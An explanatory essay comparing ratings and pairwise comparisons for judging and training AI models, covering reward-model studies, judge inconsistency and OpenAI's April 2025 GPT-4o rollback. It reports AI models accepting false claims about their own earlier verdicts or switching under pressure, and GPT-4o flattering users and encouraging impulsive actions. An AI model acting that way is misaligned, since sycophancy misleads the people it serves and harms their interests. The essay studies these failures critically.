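A single verdict may not show what a judge would usually decide. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. Each model compared every pair 50 times and scored every answer from 1 to 10, also 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's comparisons went against its most common verdict on that pair. The figure was above 20% for 28% of the tasks. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other.

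Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can produce a winner where the scores give little evidence of any difference. But single scores would have been even less consistent than the comparisons. The scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 0.85. If scores didn't have to be whole numbers, the answer with the lower true score would come out ahead about a third of the time at a true gap of 0.36, and about 41% of the time at a gap of 0.19. The comparisons were inconsistent much less often than that, so something fairly steady was influencing them. It could have been a small difference in quality, or a bias such as a liking for confident answers. The study had no correct answers to distinguish the two.

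The majority of 11 comparisons matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time, though repetition reduces random error but not bias. On a subset of the tasks, rephrasing the question without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

Asking a judge to defend its verdict is a poor substitute for asking it to judge again. In an AI version of the choice-blindness experiment, Wu had fifteen models compare 200 pairs of answers each, then told each model that it had chosen the answer it had rejected and asked it why. Nine models almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false statement in 4% to 33% of cases.

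The models could still see their first reply while answering. When that reply gave the choice without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false statement significantly more often, and the rate for one of them, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu also pressured the models openly, stating their choice correctly but urging them to reconsider and claiming that the other answer was much better. The median model then switched 91% of the time. The test used only comparisons, so it can't show that ratings are safer, but it suggests that a developer who wants a second verdict should ask in a new conversation without hinting at the first.

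### From AI judges to people

Coarse scales hide differences when people use them too, as the equally rated pairs in HelpSteer2 showed.

The size of the effects doesn't carry over as easily from AI judges to people. In the 2023 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, human ratings produced ties only about 10 percentage points more often than human comparisons did. For the AI judges in the formatting experiment, the gap was 80 to 90 points. But the pairs in the human experiment weren't designed to be equal.

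It is also unclear whether comparisons distract people more than ratings do. Tripathi and colleagues cite work by Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo on how style affects human judgements, but did not test the two formats on people. Hsee's evaluability hypothesis suggests that comparisons would not be more distracting, since a confident tone is easy to recognise in a single answer. But the livelier answer about peeling oranges won the human comparison despite its lower ratings, much as assertive answers did with the AI judges.

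People and AI judges may also need different formats because they have different knowledge. If an AI judge can identify the correct dose of a medicine, it can give a low score to an answer that states the wrong dose. A human rater who doesn't know the dose may need to see a second answer, so for questions like this, separate ratings could work well for the AI judge but badly for the person.

### Tests that favour their own format

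Choosing a format by training a model on each and seeing which turns out better still requires a format for judging the models.

Bansal and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their two reward models. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, using either comparisons or ratings. When people used comparisons, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time with answers picked at random, 39.2% with answers picked by the reward model trained on ratings, and 45.1% with answers picked by the one trained on comparisons. The table shows the gains over random picking in percentage points.

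| Reward model trained on | Gain judged by comparisons | Gain judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each format favours the model trained on it, but the evidence is uneven. The model trained on comparisons led by 5.9 points when people compared outputs, while the model trained on ratings led by only 0.7 when people rated them. With 553 instructions, the sampling error on a single win rate is about four points either way, so the 0.7-point difference could easily be chance. Ratings may also have produced more ties, which would shrink any difference between the models. The results fit the weaker claim that the advantage of training on comparisons appears when people compare outputs and largely disappears when they rate them.

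The training data came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, not from the people who judged the results, so the pattern can't come from individual raters agreeing with themselves. It also remained when the team converted the ratings into preferences before training, so the difference between the two training formulas doesn't seem to explain it.

A developer who uses comparisons for both training and testing may therefore overestimate how much the model has improved. Checks that don't rely on either format, such as whether code runs or whether a customer's purchase met their needs, would be more convincing.

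### Training on ratings, comparisons or both

Wang and colleagues ran the cleanest test of formats for training, because the same raters had judged the same answers in both formats. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on about 6,800 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. RewardBench contains 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known or judged to be better, and the reward model has to score that answer higher.

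The comparisons came with strength labels, worth 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The most successful way to use them was to multiply each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by its label m:

loss = −m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A strong preference then counts as much as three slight ones. The table shows the scores overall and in three of the benchmark's four categories. All the models did well in the fourth, ordinary chat.

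| Training data | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Comparisons without strength | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Comparisons with strength | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings, then comparisons without strength | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with strength | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

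Ratings and comparisons with strength did about equally well overall. Using both did best, but only when the comparisons included strength. Adding comparisons without strength to a model already trained on ratings slightly lowered its score. Differences of less than about a point could be due to chance on a test of this size.

No format was best in every category, even though the raters and answers were the same. Comparisons without strength ratings gave the best results on maths and code, where one answer was correct, and the worst on safety and hard chat.

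Wang and colleagues also trained reward models to read both answers and pick the better one, with or without a written explanation. None of these scored above 90.0, so training on comparisons worked better when the model still scored each answer separately.

RewardBench tests models on comparisons, some of which GPT-4 labelled. Wang and colleagues found that their best model was within about two points of its closest rival on hard-chat items labelled by people, but 11 to 19 points behind on those labelled by GPT-4. They suspect that the rival had learned GPT-4's preferences from its training data. A test can favour models that share its labeller's preferences, as well as models suited to its format.

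In 2025, Saumya Malik and colleagues released a successor to the benchmark, RewardBench 2, which has models choose among four answers instead of two. The HelpSteer2 results predate it, so they don't show whether ratings and comparisons would still perform equally well. Picking the best of four depends on small differences between good answers, which coarse ratings may miss.

Ratings seem to work better with finer scales. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate model answers on five-point scales. They trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, using all five points, three points, or two points with neutral ratings removed. On their measure, toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two, so the reduction with five points was about 22% larger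 than with two.

However, people gave only one set of answers, and the researchers merged the points afterwards, so the result shows the loss from discarding detail, not how people would answer if they saw only two options. The two-point version also had less data because it left out the neutral answers.

How ratings were combined made a larger difference. Averaging them reduced toxicity by 0.229, compared with only 0.158 for majority voting. Ali and colleagues interpret this as evidence that disagreement between raters contains useful information. The gap is another reason for caution about the 2023 experiment, which averaged its ratings but took majority votes on its comparisons.

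### Errors that accuracy doesn't reveal

A reward model's test accuracy may not reveal that a format often gives the wrong preference. Wu found that wrong labels can do a good deal of damage without lowering accuracy much. Wu trained two small reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from a public dataset, after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of them. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers fell by half when 16% of the labels were swapped for one model and 33% for the other. With 10% swapped, the first model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

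The Bradley-Terry formula explains why. If 90% of people prefer answer A, the model should learn a gap of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Now swap 20% of the labels at random. The share that favours A becomes

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

and the gap falls to about 1.0. A still scores higher than B, so the pair counts as correct. With unlimited data, random swaps would never reverse the order as long as they affected fewer than half the labels. With limited data, the smaller the gap, the more easily noise will reverse it.

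A smaller gap does no harm by itself, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but the rankings changed too. With 10% of the labels swapped, the first reward model favoured a different answer on 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy barely fell because many of these changes agreed with the test labels. When half the labels were wrong, using the reward model to select the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random, as scored by a reward model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model's own scores for the selected answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

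The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did much more damage than swapping them on the clearest 30%. Conflicts between ratings and comparisons are also more common on close pairs, so they may affect training more than you would expect from their number. But the experiment only partly imitates such conflicts, because a format that consistently favours assertive answers can reverse the gaps between scores as well as shrink them. A test in the same format will then count the reversed order as correct.

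### Why comparisons cannot settle trade-offs

Even perfectly accurate comparisons leave out how much each preference matters. Suppose a developer has two prompts, one asking for the dose of a medicine and the other for a thank-you note. Everyone prefers the right dose to the wrong one, and a warm note to a plain one. Because of limits on what training can achieve, the developer can build only two models:

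| Model | Dose | Note |
|---|---|---|
| X | Right | Plain |
| Y | Wrong | Warm |

Someone who values the right dose at 100 and the warm note at 1 should prefer model X, while someone with those values reversed should prefer model Y. Yet both give the same answers to every comparison, since each prefers the right dose and the warm note. A training method that uses only those answers must choose the same model for both, which will be wrong for one of them, and more comparisons of the same kind won't help.

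This is the idea behind Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility result. The problem would disappear if the developer could build a model that both gave the right dose and wrote a warm note, but training often improves some answers at the expense of others. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with DPO and tracked 100 test examples, the training loss fell overall but ended higher than it began on 27 of them.

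The result applies to comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A comparison between models ("Would you rather have model X or model Y?") would settle this case, but people would need to know how both behave across many prompts, which is hard to convey in one question.

Ratings don't clearly solve the problem either. A rater may give the wrong dose a 1 because it is a bad answer to a medical question, and a rude note a 1 because it is a bad thank-you note. The equal scores don't mean the two failures matter equally. The steps on the scale may also differ in size.

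Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. Their reward model learns to make the difference between its two scores match that amount w, by minimising

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

In one high-value example, the worse answer to a question about data structures was only an error message. In a low-value example, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative. The five people reported that naming an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than only choosing an answer.

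The amounts were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by exaggerating. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each person's amounts by how widely that person's answers varied. This makes answers from generous and thrifty people comparable, but it removes any real difference in how much they care overall.

As a check on quality, Whitfill and Slocum tested how well models predicted the amounts on new examples. A model trained on the amounts had an average squared error 56% lower than one trained on plain comparisons. This is another test that uses one of the competing formats. Squared error also penalises a model for using a different scale, even if its predictions for all the improvements are in the right proportion. The result shows that the amounts contain a learnable pattern, but not that they measure what matters to people better than answers to another question about importance would.

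### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between feedback from users and the impressions of its own testers. It released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

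The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but notes that it can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI reported no test of how much each change contributed, so the sycophancy can't be attributed to the ratings alone.

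Before the release, the automatic evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none reported sycophancy specifically. None of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

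Asking users for comparisons instead of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings might not have revealed the problem. The trial with users had also measured their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, along with how much they used the model. OpenAI describes the trial as positive overall, though it doesn't give separate results for each measure.

The testers differed from the users in several ways. They were experienced model designers, spent a long time with the model, and judged it by the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. Users mostly judged whether they liked an answer they had just received. OpenAI wrote in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would change the timing of its questions to users, as hindsight feedback does, as well as their form.

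One case can't show that testers' impressions are generally more reliable. OpenAI examined this disagreement because the release went badly, and it hasn't said in its posts how often testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out well. After the rollback, it committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. That decision then depends on what the company thinks the model should be like, which neither thumbs ratings nor comparisons had measured.
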